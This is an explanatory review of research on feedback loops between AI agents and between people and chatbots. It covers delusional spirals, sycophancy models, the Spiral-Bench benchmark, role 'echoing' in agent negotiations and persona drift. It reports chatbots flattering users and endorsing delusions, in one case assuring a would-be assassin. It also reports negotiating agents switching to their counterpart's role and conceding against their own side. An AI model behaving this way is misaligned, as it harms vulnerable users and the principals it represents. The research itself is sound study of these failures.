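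Some of the sympathy was lavish. A Gemini manager asked its subagent to add a line to a change log and resubmit the code, and in the same message called the subagent a "highly valued member of this team" whose work was "literally saving our release". The subagent could easily reply with gratitude, which could then prompt warmer praise.

Agents offered emotional support less often to colleagues they weren't responsible for. In another test, an agent with its own coding task could read a forum where a second agent was struggling with a mathematical proof. The struggling agent's prompt included a statement that this was its third failure in a row and a request to be candid about how work was going. Across Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5, agents offered support in 14% of these sessions, compared with 43% when they were managers.

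Claude's response to distress wasn't proportional either. Cassel et al. wrote five versions of a message from a colleague, ranging from no distress to extreme distress, and asked Claude to choose between its own task and helping. Claude kept to its task up to moderate distress and nearly always helped above that. A single loop gain can't describe this response, because a small change in wording has almost no effect at one point on the scale and a large effect at another. But the experiment measured only one choice, so it can't show whether helping would make the colleague's next message calmer or more desperate.

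### What differs between the cases

An agent can escalate even when nobody encourages it. Petersson recounts a run of Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending business, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to give up and save its remaining money. The simulation had no way to close the business and kept charging a $2 daily fee, which the agent reported to the FBI as cybercrime. When the simulated FBI didn't answer, the agent's messages became more existential and urgent, with parts in capitals. The fee stayed the same, so the escalation must have come from the agent and its accumulating context.

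| Case | Models | Main subject | Way to end it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudius and Cash overnight | Same model | Their own success | None described | Increasingly exalted |
| Vending-Bench run | One agent alone | An unwanted fee | None | Increasingly alarmed |
| Pairs in opposite moods | Same model | Casual talk | Stopped after 20 rounds | Moods mostly converged |
| Moltbook | Various | Anything | Agents could stop replying | Mostly neutral replies |

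A shared model is not enough to cause a runaway, because the pairs in opposite moods also shared one. Which model the agents share, and its tendencies, may still matter. Fazzi and colleagues used older, smaller models and forced each pair to start in disagreement, whereas Claudius and Cash agreed about most things and ran on a model inclined to be helpful. Anthropic blames many of the shop's problems on training to be helpful, which led the agents to act like a friend who wants to be nice.

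Having nothing left to do probably contributes to the escalation. At night, Claudius and Cash would have had few customers to answer and mostly had each other's reports to respond to. Anthropic compares their messages to the "spiritual bliss" that copies of Claude drift into when they talk without a task. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) found the same drift in 60-message conversations without a task. It appeared in four of seven models, each from a different company, while the other three, including Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly avoided it.

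Praise is more likely than casual talk to lead to grandiose claims, because each compliment encourages a larger one and no fact in the conversation limits its size. The asymmetry on Moltbook is weak evidence for this. Feng and colleagues also studied approval there and found that 71% of 9,214 agents with a stated persona strayed further from it after their most upvoted post. But agents drifted from their personas over time anyway, so the upvotes may not have caused this. Emotion can also rise while the claims stay the same, as it did in a recorded debate between agents whose positions didn't change.

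The lack of a stopping rule gives any of these tendencies more time to develop, although by itself it may produce only repetition. In one of Fazzi and colleagues' conversations, the two characters said goodbye after discussing flamenco, but the program required 20 rounds in total, so they kept saying goodbye for 13 more rounds, sometimes with only emojis. Agents on Moltbook were free to leave a thread and usually did.

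A third agent could also intervene, but some models do so much more readily than others. Cassel and colleagues asked models to monitor conversations in which one agent abused another, and told them that each intervention would leave about 30 other conversations unreviewed. GPT-5.5 intervened in 24% of cases and Grok 4.3 in 97%. Those conversations were openly hostile, and a monitor might be less likely to interrupt two agents who are congratulating each other.

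## What do human–chatbot delusional spirals show about the same feedback?

A person and a chatbot influence each other as two agents do, since each reads and answers what the other wrote. Some of these conversations go on for weeks and leave the person certain of something false, which researchers call a delusional spiral. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) recount the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025 and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel chatbots have harmed them, has documented almost 300 cases.

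Chandra and colleagues examined whether delusional spirals depend on faulty reasoning by the person. They built a mathematical model in which the person reasons perfectly, and asked whether a flattering chatbot could still mislead her.

### A rational user and an agreeable chatbot

The user in the model wants to know which of two statements is true, for instance whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. She starts out undecided, at 50%. In each round she states an opinion, which the model picks at random in proportion to her current belief, so a user who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous will say so 70% of the time. The chatbot then draws two relevant facts, which could be headlines from that day's news, and reports one of them. Finally, she updates her belief by Bayes' rule:

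new odds = old odds × (probability of this report if vaccines are dangerous ÷ probability if they are safe).

In the simulations, she knows that a worrying headline turns up 60% of the time if vaccines are dangerous and 40% of the time if they are safe, and that these percentages are reversed for a reassuring headline. A worrying headline therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5, and a reassuring one divides them by 1.5.

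But she wrongly assumes that the chatbot always picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. With probability π, it instead reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes something up if neither fact supports it. It has no goal of convincing her of either statement.

Suppose that vaccines are safe, and that she opens by saying she has doubts about the flu shot. The chatbot mentions a child's severe allergic reaction. Her odds that vaccines are dangerous rise from 1 to 1.5, or a 60% belief, which makes her more likely to voice doubts again in the second round. If she does, and the chatbot tells another alarming story, her odds rise to 2.25 (69%). A third such round takes them to 3.375 (77%). Once she has heard twelve more worrying reports than reassuring ones, she is over 99% sure of a falsehood, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic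 spiral.

The chatbot in this story only agrees with what she said (a loop gain of 1), so the claim never grows. Her confidence still grows because she counts each agreeable reply as new evidence, when it partly repeats her own opinion.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π. Catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot (π = 0). They happened in half of the conversations with a chatbot that always flattered (π = 1), because its replies did not depend on the facts. Even at π = 0.1, the rate was significantly above the impartial baseline. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement by Fanous and colleagues that puts π at roughly 0.5–0.7 for leading models.

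They also tested a chatbot that made up claims at random rather than to support the user's opinion. It caused some spirals, but fewer at every level of π. Random falsehoods are therefore less dangerous than falsehoods that support the user's opinion.

### Why true statements and warnings are only a partial cure

A chatbot can still mislead the user even with the obvious remedy of stopping it from inventing things, because it can choose which of two true headlines to report. If vaccines are safe, each headline has a 40% chance of being worrying, so the chance that at least one of the two is worrying is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. A flattering chatbot can therefore support the user's doubts with a true headline in 64% of rounds, while an impartial one would report a worrying headline in only 40%.

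A little more arithmetic shows how this can tip over. When the user says that vaccines are safe, a chatbot that always flatters reports a worrying fact only if both facts are worrying, which happens 16% of the time. If p is her belief in the danger, her chance of hearing something worrying in the next round is

0.64 × p + 0.16 × (1 − p) = 0.16 + 0.48 × p.

At p = 50% this comes to 40%, no worse than with an impartial chatbot. When p is above about 71%, it exceeds one half, and true statements then move her further from the truth on average. Three unlucky rounds at the start are enough to pass that point, since they take her to 77%. With a chatbot that flatters half the time, the tipping point rises to about 92%, and below π = 0.42 there isn't one, although the flattery still slows her return to the truth. This is consistent with the simulations, in which truthful chatbots caused fewer spirals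 than ones that made things up, but the rate still rose with π.

The other remedy is to warn the user. In this version she knows exactly how a flattering chatbot operates but not how flattering hers is, so she estimates π and the truth about vaccines together. If she starts by considering every value of π equally likely, she gives a worrying report that matches her stated doubts a probability of 0.8 if vaccines are dangerous and 0.7 if they are safe. The first such report raises her belief that they are dangerous from 50% to 53%, compared with 60% for the unwarned user. A report that contradicts her doubts keeps its full weight, since a flattering chatbot wouldn't have given it.

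Warned users spiralled far less often. Flattery still raised the rate significantly for π between 0.1 and 0.5, but the rate fell again from 0.6 upwards, because warned users can tell that a chatbot is flattering them when it nearly always agrees. A warned user is therefore most at risk from a chatbot that flatters her some of the time and is informative the rest.

Oddly, with both remedies in place, a flattering chatbot that could only tell the truth was more effective against a warned user than one that could invent facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected truths leave fewer statistical traces for her to notice. Another possible reason, based on the likelihoods, is that a true fact deserves more weight than a possibly invented one, even when the chatbot selected it. If she knows that the chatbot never lies, the first worrying report moves her belief to 58% instead of 53%.

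Still, the remaining danger to a warned user is small. If her assumptions about the chatbot are correct, Bayesian updating limits her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood to 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of flattery she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates still matter with a billion users. The large effects occur when the user treats agreement as independent evidence, and a warning doesn't necessarily stop real people from doing that. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but kept spiralling.

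### Four pathways in the chat records

The model proves that such a spiral is possible, but not that real ones happen this way. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat histories of 19 people, mostly members of the Human Line Project. A language model labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, meaning a belief that is impossible or wildly implausible. Many of the delusions were about chatbot sentience or pseudoscientific theories with mystical elements. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and the people in 15.3% of theirs.

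Mehta and colleagues then estimated how much one such message raises the chance of later ones. The influence can take four pathways: from the person to the chatbot, from the chatbot to the person, from the person's messages to that person's own later messages, and from the chatbot's messages to its own later ones. On each pathway, a message that endorses a delusion has an effect on the nth later message of

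β × e^(−λ × n),

where β is the strength of the influence and λ the speed at which it decays. The count n includes only messages by the speaker being influenced. The effects of successive messages add up, so a new endorsement can arrive before the influence of the last one has faded. The sum is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, and an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by 2.7.

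| Pathway | Strength β | Decay λ | Effect on the next message | Effect on the third | Average in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to person | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Person to self | 1.01 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 1.09 |

Mehta and colleagues estimated the strengths, decay rates and averages, and the two columns of effects follow from the formula. For a typical participant, after one delusional message from the person, the chance that the chatbot's next message endorses a delusion rises from about 7% to 21%. After one from the chatbot, the chance that the person's next message is delusional rises from about 5% to 8%.

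The person's influence on the chatbot is strong but brief. Its curve starts at 5.68 and the chatbot's influence on the person at 1.25, but the first decays faster. They are equal when

5.68 × e^(−1.51 × n) = 1.25 × e^(−0.86 × n),

which gives n = ln(5.68 ÷ 1.25) ÷ (1.51 − 0.86), or about 2.3. The person's influence is therefore larger for the first two messages, and the chatbot's is larger from the third onwards. Both have become small by then, and a chatbot's endorsement raises the odds of the person's third message being delusional by only about 10%. The chatbot's average influence over the whole record is larger mostly because chatbots endorsed delusions so much more often, and the uncertainty ranges of the two averages overlap.

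The clearest result is that the chatbot's influence on itself was, on average, nearly three times as large as any other pathway. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that a person sets spinning. For about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, their own earlier messages had raised the odds of a delusion at least sevenfold. The corresponding share for people was 2.8%. The estimates imply that after a long unbroken run of endorsements, the chatbot would have an 81% chance of endorsing a delusion again in its next message, even if the person had stopped saying anything delusional.

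Sycophancy, the usual explanation, accounts for how the person and the chatbot influence each other, but not for the most persistent pathway, which involves no exchange between them. Chandra and colleagues' model leaves out this pathway because its chatbot has no memory. A chatbot that stood by its earlier endorsements would keep supporting the user's belief even in rounds when the user doubted it, which would probably make spirals worse than in their simulations.

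The figures come from 19 people who volunteered their records because they felt harmed, so they describe conversations that went wrong rather than conversations in general. They also depend on judgments about whether a message endorses a delusion. Three human raters agreed only moderately, with a κ of 0.60 for the chatbots' messages and 0.53 for the people's (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). About a quarter of the chatbot messages that the automatic labeller flagged were not delusional by the raters' majority vote.

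The analysis shows temporal dependence, but it doesn't prove that one message caused another. When Mehta and colleagues removed the pathway from chatbot to person, the model predicted the people's messages much less well (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom, far beyond chance). But a third factor could influence both sides' messages. If a person and a chatbot spend an evening on one delusional theory, the chatbot will endorse it many times in a row, and it is impossible to tell from the records whether it was staying consistent with its earlier messages or just staying on the subject. The labelling may also have inflated the dependence. The labeller read the three preceding messages along with each new one, so a delusional message may have made later messages look more delusional too.

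An experiment would settle the matter, but nobody can ethically draw people into delusions to see what happens.

### Experiments in which the user is also a model

Researchers have got round this problem by having a language model play the user. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, started from the posts of 1,166 people who wrote often in Reddit forums about hallucinations, paranoia and feelings of unreality. For each person, they gave five of the posts to a small model, GPT-5-nano, and told it to reply in that person's style in one to three sentences. This simulated user then talked to GPT-5, or to a small Llama or Qwen model, for 34 turns. For comparison, they built other simulated users from forums on subjects like cooking and engineering.

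They gave every message from the simulated user a DelusionScore, which is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text belongs with the delusion-related posts. The classifier was trained on posts from both kinds of forum. When two of the researchers rated 100 messages themselves, the score matched their ratings 76% of the time.

Among simulated users based on the delusion-related posts, the score rose by about 0.02 per turn with all three chatbots. In the comparison group, it fell by slightly more than 0.01 per turn. In one conversation, a user names a café they daydream about running, and the chatbot replies that the name "feels inevitable". The user says the café feels remembered, not imagined, and the chatbot agrees that it sounds like memory. The user's score rises from 0.42 to 0.90 over 17 messages.

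Shimgekar and colleagues then tried correcting the chatbot turn by turn. Before each reply, they put the current DelusionScore into its prompt and told it to respond accordingly. The score then fell by 0.017 to 0.019 per turn. In the café conversation, the chatbot now answered that naming a place doesn't mean it exists, and the score fell from 0.42 to 0.21. The score contains no information about cafés, only about how the conversation is going, but this was enough to make the chatbot dampen the delusion instead of amplifying it. The experiment doesn't show whether the score had to be accurate, since simply mentioning delusion in the prompt might have had the same effect.

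Language models played both sides of the conversation in this experiment, and when the chatbot was GPT-5, both models came from the same family. Shimgekar and colleagues warn that the two models may have reinforced each other in ways that a person and a chatbot would not. This weakens the experiment as evidence about people, but makes it a fairly direct demonstration that two models can drift together and that a monitor outside the conversation can reverse the drift.

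The rising score doesn't show that the loop gain was above 1. The simulated user's prompt contained the same five posts at every turn, and a constant push like that can raise the score for a while even if the gain is below 1. The slope didn't shrink when the researchers extended the conversations with Qwen from 20 turns to 50, which counts against an early levelling off. But the trend isn't robust for every chatbot. When the researchers repeated the analysis without matching the two groups for writing style and activity, the score still rose with Llama, barely rose with Qwen and was flat with GPT-5.

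The simulated users also sometimes stopped behaving like people. One conversation from the comparison group begins with a remark about somebody's fat paycheck. By the eighth exchange, the "user" offers, as an assistant would, to design sales packages if the chatbot supplies a buyer profile. Some of the decline in the comparison group's scores may therefore come from simulated users acting like assistants.

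Spiral-Bench, a benchmark by Sam Paech, also has two models talk to each other and measures only one of them. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), which Paech co-wrote, describes the setup. Kimi K2, an open model, plays the user in 20-turn conversations that start from 30 prompts on themes such as conspiracies, mania and AI consciousness. GPT-5 grades each reply by the chatbot under test for behaviours like pushback, flattery and reinforcement of delusions.

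One side's escalation is also partly scripted. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes Kimi K2 as playing a "seeker" who is easily influenced and quick to trust, and the post *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) says the character eventually starts ranting about delusional beliefs. The post's own tests used other simulated users, and Claude 4 Sonnet did well with those, though it had done poorly on Spiral-Bench. How far a chatbot escalates therefore depends on both the chatbot and its partner, as one would expect if the loop gain is the product of the two agents' gains.

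Kirgis and colleagues also compared ChatGPT's website with its API. Most people use ChatGPT through the website or app, while programs call the model through the API. The researchers ran 56 conversations with Kimi K2 playing the user, half through each route, and copied the website messages by hand. The older ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and other harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, while ChatGPT-5 showed slightly less through the API. When the team tested the same API model again two months later, its behaviour had reversed.

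API results can be misleading in a study of what people experience, but they are the relevant results for agents, which normally run through an API. The reversal means that a pair of agents could become more or less prone to escalate without anyone changing their instructions. The grading is rough, since two human graders' scores for individual turns correlated at only 0.41, but the main findings were the same whether a person or GPT-5 did the grading.

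### Folie à deux

In folie à deux, a psychiatric condition that Lasègue and Falret described in 1877, two people in a close relationship come to hold the same delusion. Typically, one of them has more influence, and the pair is cut off from people who might correct them. Mehta and colleagues use folie à deux as the analogy for the feedback they measured, with a vulnerable person introducing a false belief that the conversation then reinforces.

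Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to No One*, argue that a chatbot makes the inequality extreme. The person supplies all the belief and emotion, and the chatbot only has to supply fluent, responsive text. They think this explains why corrections from a chatbot so often fail. A friend who objects to a delusion risks the friendship, which gives the objection force. A chatbot loses nothing by objecting and carries on as pleasantly as before, so the person can treat the objection as a formality. In an exchange they present as typical, the chatbot mentions that it follows guidelines, and the user concludes that it is being prevented from speaking freely.

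This argument is philosophical and includes no measurements. The DelusionScore experiment gives some reason to doubt it, since a chatbot with no stake in the matter lowered the score once its replies changed. But the user in that experiment was a language model and had no attachment to defend.

Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, points out that a couple recalling an event together add details but also check and correct one another. A chatbot can give the same feeling of confirmation without checking or correcting the user. Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who told his chatbot companion that he was an assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. It assured him that he was "well trained", and in December 2021 he went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow.

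Two agents fit the old description better in some ways than a person and a chatbot do. They can be equally matched, and they are isolated from the first message unless somebody gives them tools or a human reader. A person usually becomes isolated gradually, by giving up on friends and relatives who disagree. But a delusion is something a person believes, and text about a delusion in an agent's context may not reflect any belief. The comparison is useful for describing the structure of the situation, and it needn't imply that agents can be ill.

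### From one person to two agents

The measurements come from people or from models playing people, so how much of this applies to conversations between two agents is mostly inference.

Chandra and colleagues' result should carry over wherever one agent treats another's agreement as independent evidence. It also implies that checking outside facts protects a pair of agents only if what they look up doesn't depend on what they already think. If the editor in the web-shop example had searched the order database only for weeks in which the new checkout page looked good, every figure it reported could have been true, and the two agents would still have become surer of their mistake.

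The chatbot's influence on itself ought to carry over as well, and a pair of agents would have it twice. Mehta and colleagues' estimates allow a rough calculation. Suppose that two chatbots talk to each other, and that each reacts to the other's messages as the chatbots in the records reacted to people. If both have been endorsing delusions in a share p of their messages, the log-odds of another endorsement are about

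−2.57 + 1.61 × p + 4.03 × p.

The first number is the chatbots' baseline. The second and third are the effects of the partner's messages and the agent's own, each summed over all later messages. The conversation is in balance when the formula gives back the same p it started with, which happens at roughly 16%, 33% and 94%. The middle value is a tipping point. A pair that stays below it tends to drift back to occasional delusional messages, while a pair that rises above it tends to end up endorsing delusions nearly all the time.

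The same calculation for an average person and an average chatbot gives a single balance point, with about 12% of the chatbot's messages delusional. On these numbers, people keep the rate low because they start from a lower baseline and are less affected by a chatbot's delusional messages than a chatbot is by theirs. The true figure for the chatbots was 29%, so the estimate is far too low, probably because the 19 participants differed widely and delusional messages came in streaks. The calculation also treats temporal dependence as causation. It gives a reason to take the possibility of two stable outcomes seriously, but its percentages shouldn't be trusted.

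The formula leaves out other protections that a person has. People sleep, which gives the influence of the last messages time to fade, whereas Claudius and Cash could carry on until morning. People also get hungry and have friends who ask questions, so they are exposed to things the chatbot didn't write. They can also leave the conversation, and most people evidently do stop or never start to spiral. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, though Brosnahan and Lipińska, who cite the figure, caution that it doesn't show whether the distress came before or after the chatbot.

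Some of the difficulties people face in these spirals don't arise between agents. A person who has grown attached to a chatbot may feel a loss when they close the window, and may hold the delusional belief for months afterwards. An operator can end a conversation between agents at any point, delete the exalted messages and restart from an earlier one. Nothing of the episode then remains unless a program saved it to memory.

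Researchers can also plant a single delusional message in a conversation between agents, which would be unethical with people, and then relabel it, as in the test proposed earlier for separating the mechanisms. This would measure two of the four pathways directly and show whether a chatbot's large influence on itself is real or only reflects conversations that stayed on one subject.

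## Why do agents slip into each other's roles?

In the delusion experiments, a model playing a user ended up offering to design sales packages, as an assistant would. This resembles the echoing that Shekkizhar and colleagues found in their bargaining experiments, where an agent abandons its assigned role and speaks or acts as if it had its partner's role. Picking up a partner's wording doesn't by itself count as echoing, since a customer's agent can borrow the hotel's phrases and still bargain for the customer.

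In one hotel conversation, the hotel's agent offered a king room with breakfast and late checkout for $145, or for $140 if the customer's agent confirmed at once. The customer's agent took the $140 offer and gave the name John Smith, and the hotel's agent confirmed the reservation. The customer's agent then replied as if it were the hotel's, writing "You are all set, Mr. Smith!", repeating the terms and saying it looked forward to welcoming him to the hotel. In another conversation, the customer's agent switched roles before a deal was made. It proposed a package, as the hotel would, and the hotel's agent accepted without remarking on the switch.

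John Smith lost nothing, because the booking was already complete. A purchasing agent did worse when it wrote a formal offer to sell the 100,000 battery cells it was supposed to buy. But a slip can also help the agent's own side. A car dealer's agent asked $35,500 for a Toyota and another $500 for a backup camera. The buyer's agent, talking like a dealer, said it could include the camera and keep the total at $35,000, and the dealer's agent agreed. Shekkizhar and colleagues report that the value of the deals varied widely within the same setup, but they don't give the average cost of a slip.

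### How often it happens

Shekkizhar and colleagues paired 22 versions of the customer's agent with three of the seller's, for a total of 66 configurations. The customers ran on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, some of them at several levels of reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before it replies). They ran each configuration at least ten times, producing more than 2,500 conversations.

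Echoing rates ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the customer's model. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed the most, at 64–73% in every kind of deal, while GPT-5 stayed between 2% and 10%. GPT-4o varied from 17% in supply-chain purchasing to 58% in car sales. Larger models were not reliably better. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 echoed in only 11.5% of conversations, close to the 70-billion-parameter version's 9.1%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

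These figures are based on judgments by GPT-4o, which agreed with human reviewers 91.1% of the time. It flagged 95% of the cases that the reviewers considered echoing, and the reviewers agreed with 87% of the cases it flagged.

Reasoning made little difference. Models that reasoned before replying echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% for models that didn't. The rate was nearly the same at low (32.7%), medium (32.8%) and high (32.9%) reasoning effort. In the reasoning that Shekkizhar and colleagues could read, the models rarely checked whether a message suited their role.

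The researchers looked for echoing only in the conversations that ended in a deal, which were about 93% of the total. A developer who counted only completed bookings would have missed every case they report.

They also tried a medical consultation, in which neither agent was selling anything. Only a few models echoed there, including GPT-5 (2%) and the Gemini 2.5 models (15–18%). One patient's agent, discussing its own blood sugar readings, told the doctor's agent that "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like". Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that a doctor's clear authority helps keep the roles apart. Authority can't fully explain the results, because the small Llama model echoed in 30% of the consultations, far more often than in the sales conversations.

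### A habit of serving

In all three kinds of deal, the customer's agent slipped more often than the seller's. Shekkizhar and colleagues attribute this to training, in which chat models learn to be assistants, booking agents and support staff for human customers but get little practice at being the customer. An agent playing the customer may fall back on the role it knows. Luo and Laban (2026), who describe a system called *SPASM* for generating conversations between agents, propose the same explanation for agents that play someone seeking help.

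Some of the models' reasoning fits this account. After a booking, one customer's agent reasoned that "the user" wouldn't care about its score and that it should thank them politely and wrap up. But its next message was addressed to the hotel's agent, whose messages had probably arrived under the "user" label.

The comparison between customers and sellers has two weaknesses. The customer's prompt begins "You are a customer agent", which is easy to misread as "customer service agent", whereas "hotel agent" is unambiguous. The researchers also tested 22 versions of the customer against only three sellers, which ran on models they describe as low-echoing. Yet one of those models, GPT-4o, had a 58% echoing rate as a car buyer, so the role probably matters as well as the model.

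An older experiment seems to show agents slipping in the opposite direction. In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) had two GPT-3.5 agents work on a task, one as a user who gives instructions and the other as an assistant who carries them out. Sometimes the assistant gave the instructions and the user followed them, which the researchers called role flipping. They put "Never flip roles!" into both prompts and ended any conversation in which the assistant issued an instruction. The assistant may have been doing what it usually does, though, since chatbots often answer a question with steps for the person to follow. The agent playing the user then became the helper by obeying. This is compatible with a habit of serving but doesn't prove one.

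In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default character that training gives a model, using three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant or a ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing. The Assistant Axis is the average activation when the model answers as itself, minus the average when it is fully playing a character. Consultants and reviewers were near the assistant end, and bards and ghosts were near the other.

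Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away from it when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where a model's next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its last reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on what it has just read rather than on its previous position. This suggests that a partner who returns to ordinary tasks could bring a drifting model back toward the assistant end quite quickly.

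The researchers didn't test agents in opposing roles, and echoing may involve movement towards the assistant end instead. A customer's agent that asks the hotel whether it can help with anything else has probably moved in that direction. When the researchers artificially pushed Llama and Gemma far from the assistant end, the models wrote mystical, theatrical prose. Drift away from the assistant may therefore be more relevant to the night-time messages of Claudius and Cash than to echoing.

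### Who said what

A program that connects two agents can also confuse them by mislabelling the conversation. The simplest such program gives both agents the same transcript with fixed labels, so labels that are correct for one agent are reversed for the other.

Luo and Laban studied this with a client, who has a problem and a personality, and a responder, who listens and replies. They compared plain concatenation, which adds each message to a shared transcript, with a history rewritten from each agent's own viewpoint. The rewriting program stores every message with its speaker's name. Before agent i replies, it gives each message by speaker s the label

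φᵢ(s) = SELF if s = i, and PARTNER otherwise.

The words and their order stay the same. The table shows how this works for the first three messages of one conversation. The exact labels are illustrative, because Luo and Laban don't show a labelled history in either format.

| Message | Shared transcript | Client's own view | Responder's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The responder asks what the client would like to talk about | Assistant | Partner | Self |
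| The client feels overwhelmed by financial planning | User | Self | Partner |
| The responder suggests starting with goals and monthly savings | Assistant | Partner | Self |

With the shared transcript, the model has to write the client's next message, but the responder's advice carries the label that normally marks the model's own words. In the actual conversation, which used concatenation, the client went on to ask whether the responder had thought about making a budget. By the client's seventh message, the two had swapped roles, with the client offering emotional support and the responder thanking it.

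Luo and Laban created 50 personalities and, for each of nine pairings of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus, ran three conversations of up to 20 messages per personality. Two people and an LLM judge then checked the conversations for echoing. The human readers found none when each agent had its own view. The table gives the other rates.

| Client | Responder | Shared transcript, humans | Shared transcript, judge | Own view, judge |
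|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 76% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek | 63% | 64% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen | 57% | 52% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek | GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 4% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 41% | 32% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek | Qwen | 24% | 20% | 9.2% |
| Qwen | GPT-4o-mini | 9% | 8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen | DeepSeek | 33% | 22% | 12.5% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 19% | 16% | 7.2% |

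The human readers found no echoing in the rewritten conversations, but that count may be too low. They agreed with 97% of the judge's reports of echoing in the shared-transcript conversations, yet rejected all of its reports in the rewritten ones. Although the readers couldn't see the judge's verdicts, they may have known which format they were reading, because they labelled all of the rewritten conversations and only a sample of the others. Even by the judge's count, echoing fell in eight of the nine pairings, often by more than half.

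Relabelling had a smaller effect on persona drift, a gradual change in an agent's character that does not necessarily bring it closer to its partner's role. Before and during the conversation, Luo and Laban asked the client the same questions about its values, motivation and way of coping with stress. They scored the change in the meaning of its answers on a scale from 0 to 2. Relabelling reduced this drift by 0.006 to 0.042, and the smallest reduction could easily be due to chance.

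Mislabelled histories can't explain why many agents echoed in the hotel conversations, because Shekkizhar and colleagues had already given each agent its own version of the history. Correct formatting therefore doesn't guarantee that agents keep to their roles, although bad formatting can evidently cause echoing. The difference between the two studies could come from the models or from the task, since the client in SPASM had nothing to bargain over.

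### Do the instructions fade?

Echoing tends to start late. On average, the first slip came at turn 7.6 and conversations lasted 9.6 turns. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that an agent attends less to its instructions as the conversation gets longer.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found some support for this in an older model, Llama 2 70B. They gave two copies different system prompts and let them talk for eight rounds. One copy might have to answer everything in French, for example, while the other had to be joyful. At each round, the researchers replaced the partner's last message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and a program checked whether the answer was in French. Across 200 pairs of prompts, the agents followed their own instructions less and less and gradually began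 to follow their partner's, which they could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

When a model writes, it gives each earlier fragment of text a weight, called attention, that determines how much the fragment influences the next one. The weights add up to 1. Li, Liu and colleagues tracked π, the share that goes to the system prompt, in a smaller Llama 2 model. They found that π stayed almost level while the agent wrote a message and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If attention were spread evenly, π would decline smoothly, and a prompt of 100 fragments would get 10% of the attention after 1,000 fragments and 5% after 2,000. In their simplified mathematical model, the partner's text causes the loss, and the agent's own text adds little to it.

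The paper claims only that fading attention and fading obedience occurred together, not that one caused the other. Fading attention could explain why an agent stops following its instructions, but the agent should then go back to its default behaviour. Something else has to explain why it takes on its partner's behaviour instead. The tendency to continue whatever is in the context is an obvious candidate.

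*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) separates the effect of conversation length from the effect of losing the instructions. An agent named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, talked with a person and also received regular automatic prompts to check whether anything needed doing. One day it answered a greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. Fraile Navarro first guessed that the repeated prompts had worn the persona away. The cause was a software fault that left the persona out of the system prompt on every turn after the first, although the earlier conversation was still in the context.

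In tests that supplied the persona on every turn, Paul never slipped out of character in 46 attempts. Without it, he slipped in 37 of 40 sessions. The number of automatic exchanges made no clear difference, as he slipped in all ten sessions after one exchange and in all ten after fifteen. Restoring the persona brought him back into character in all ten cases. After a lively conversation with a person, Paul stayed in character in all 20 sessions without the persona, so the conversation history can sometimes keep an agent in its role too.

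For this model, having the instructions clearly mattered more than the length of the conversation, at least up to fifteen short exchanges. The result is weaker evidence about echoing, because the automatic prompts offered no role to copy. It does support the idea of a trained default, since the agent fell back on being Claude, an AI assistant. Sometimes the change didn't show in the conversation. In one test, ten agents without the persona chatted normally, so an LLM judge looking for out-of-role remarks would have missed the change, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when asked who was speaking.

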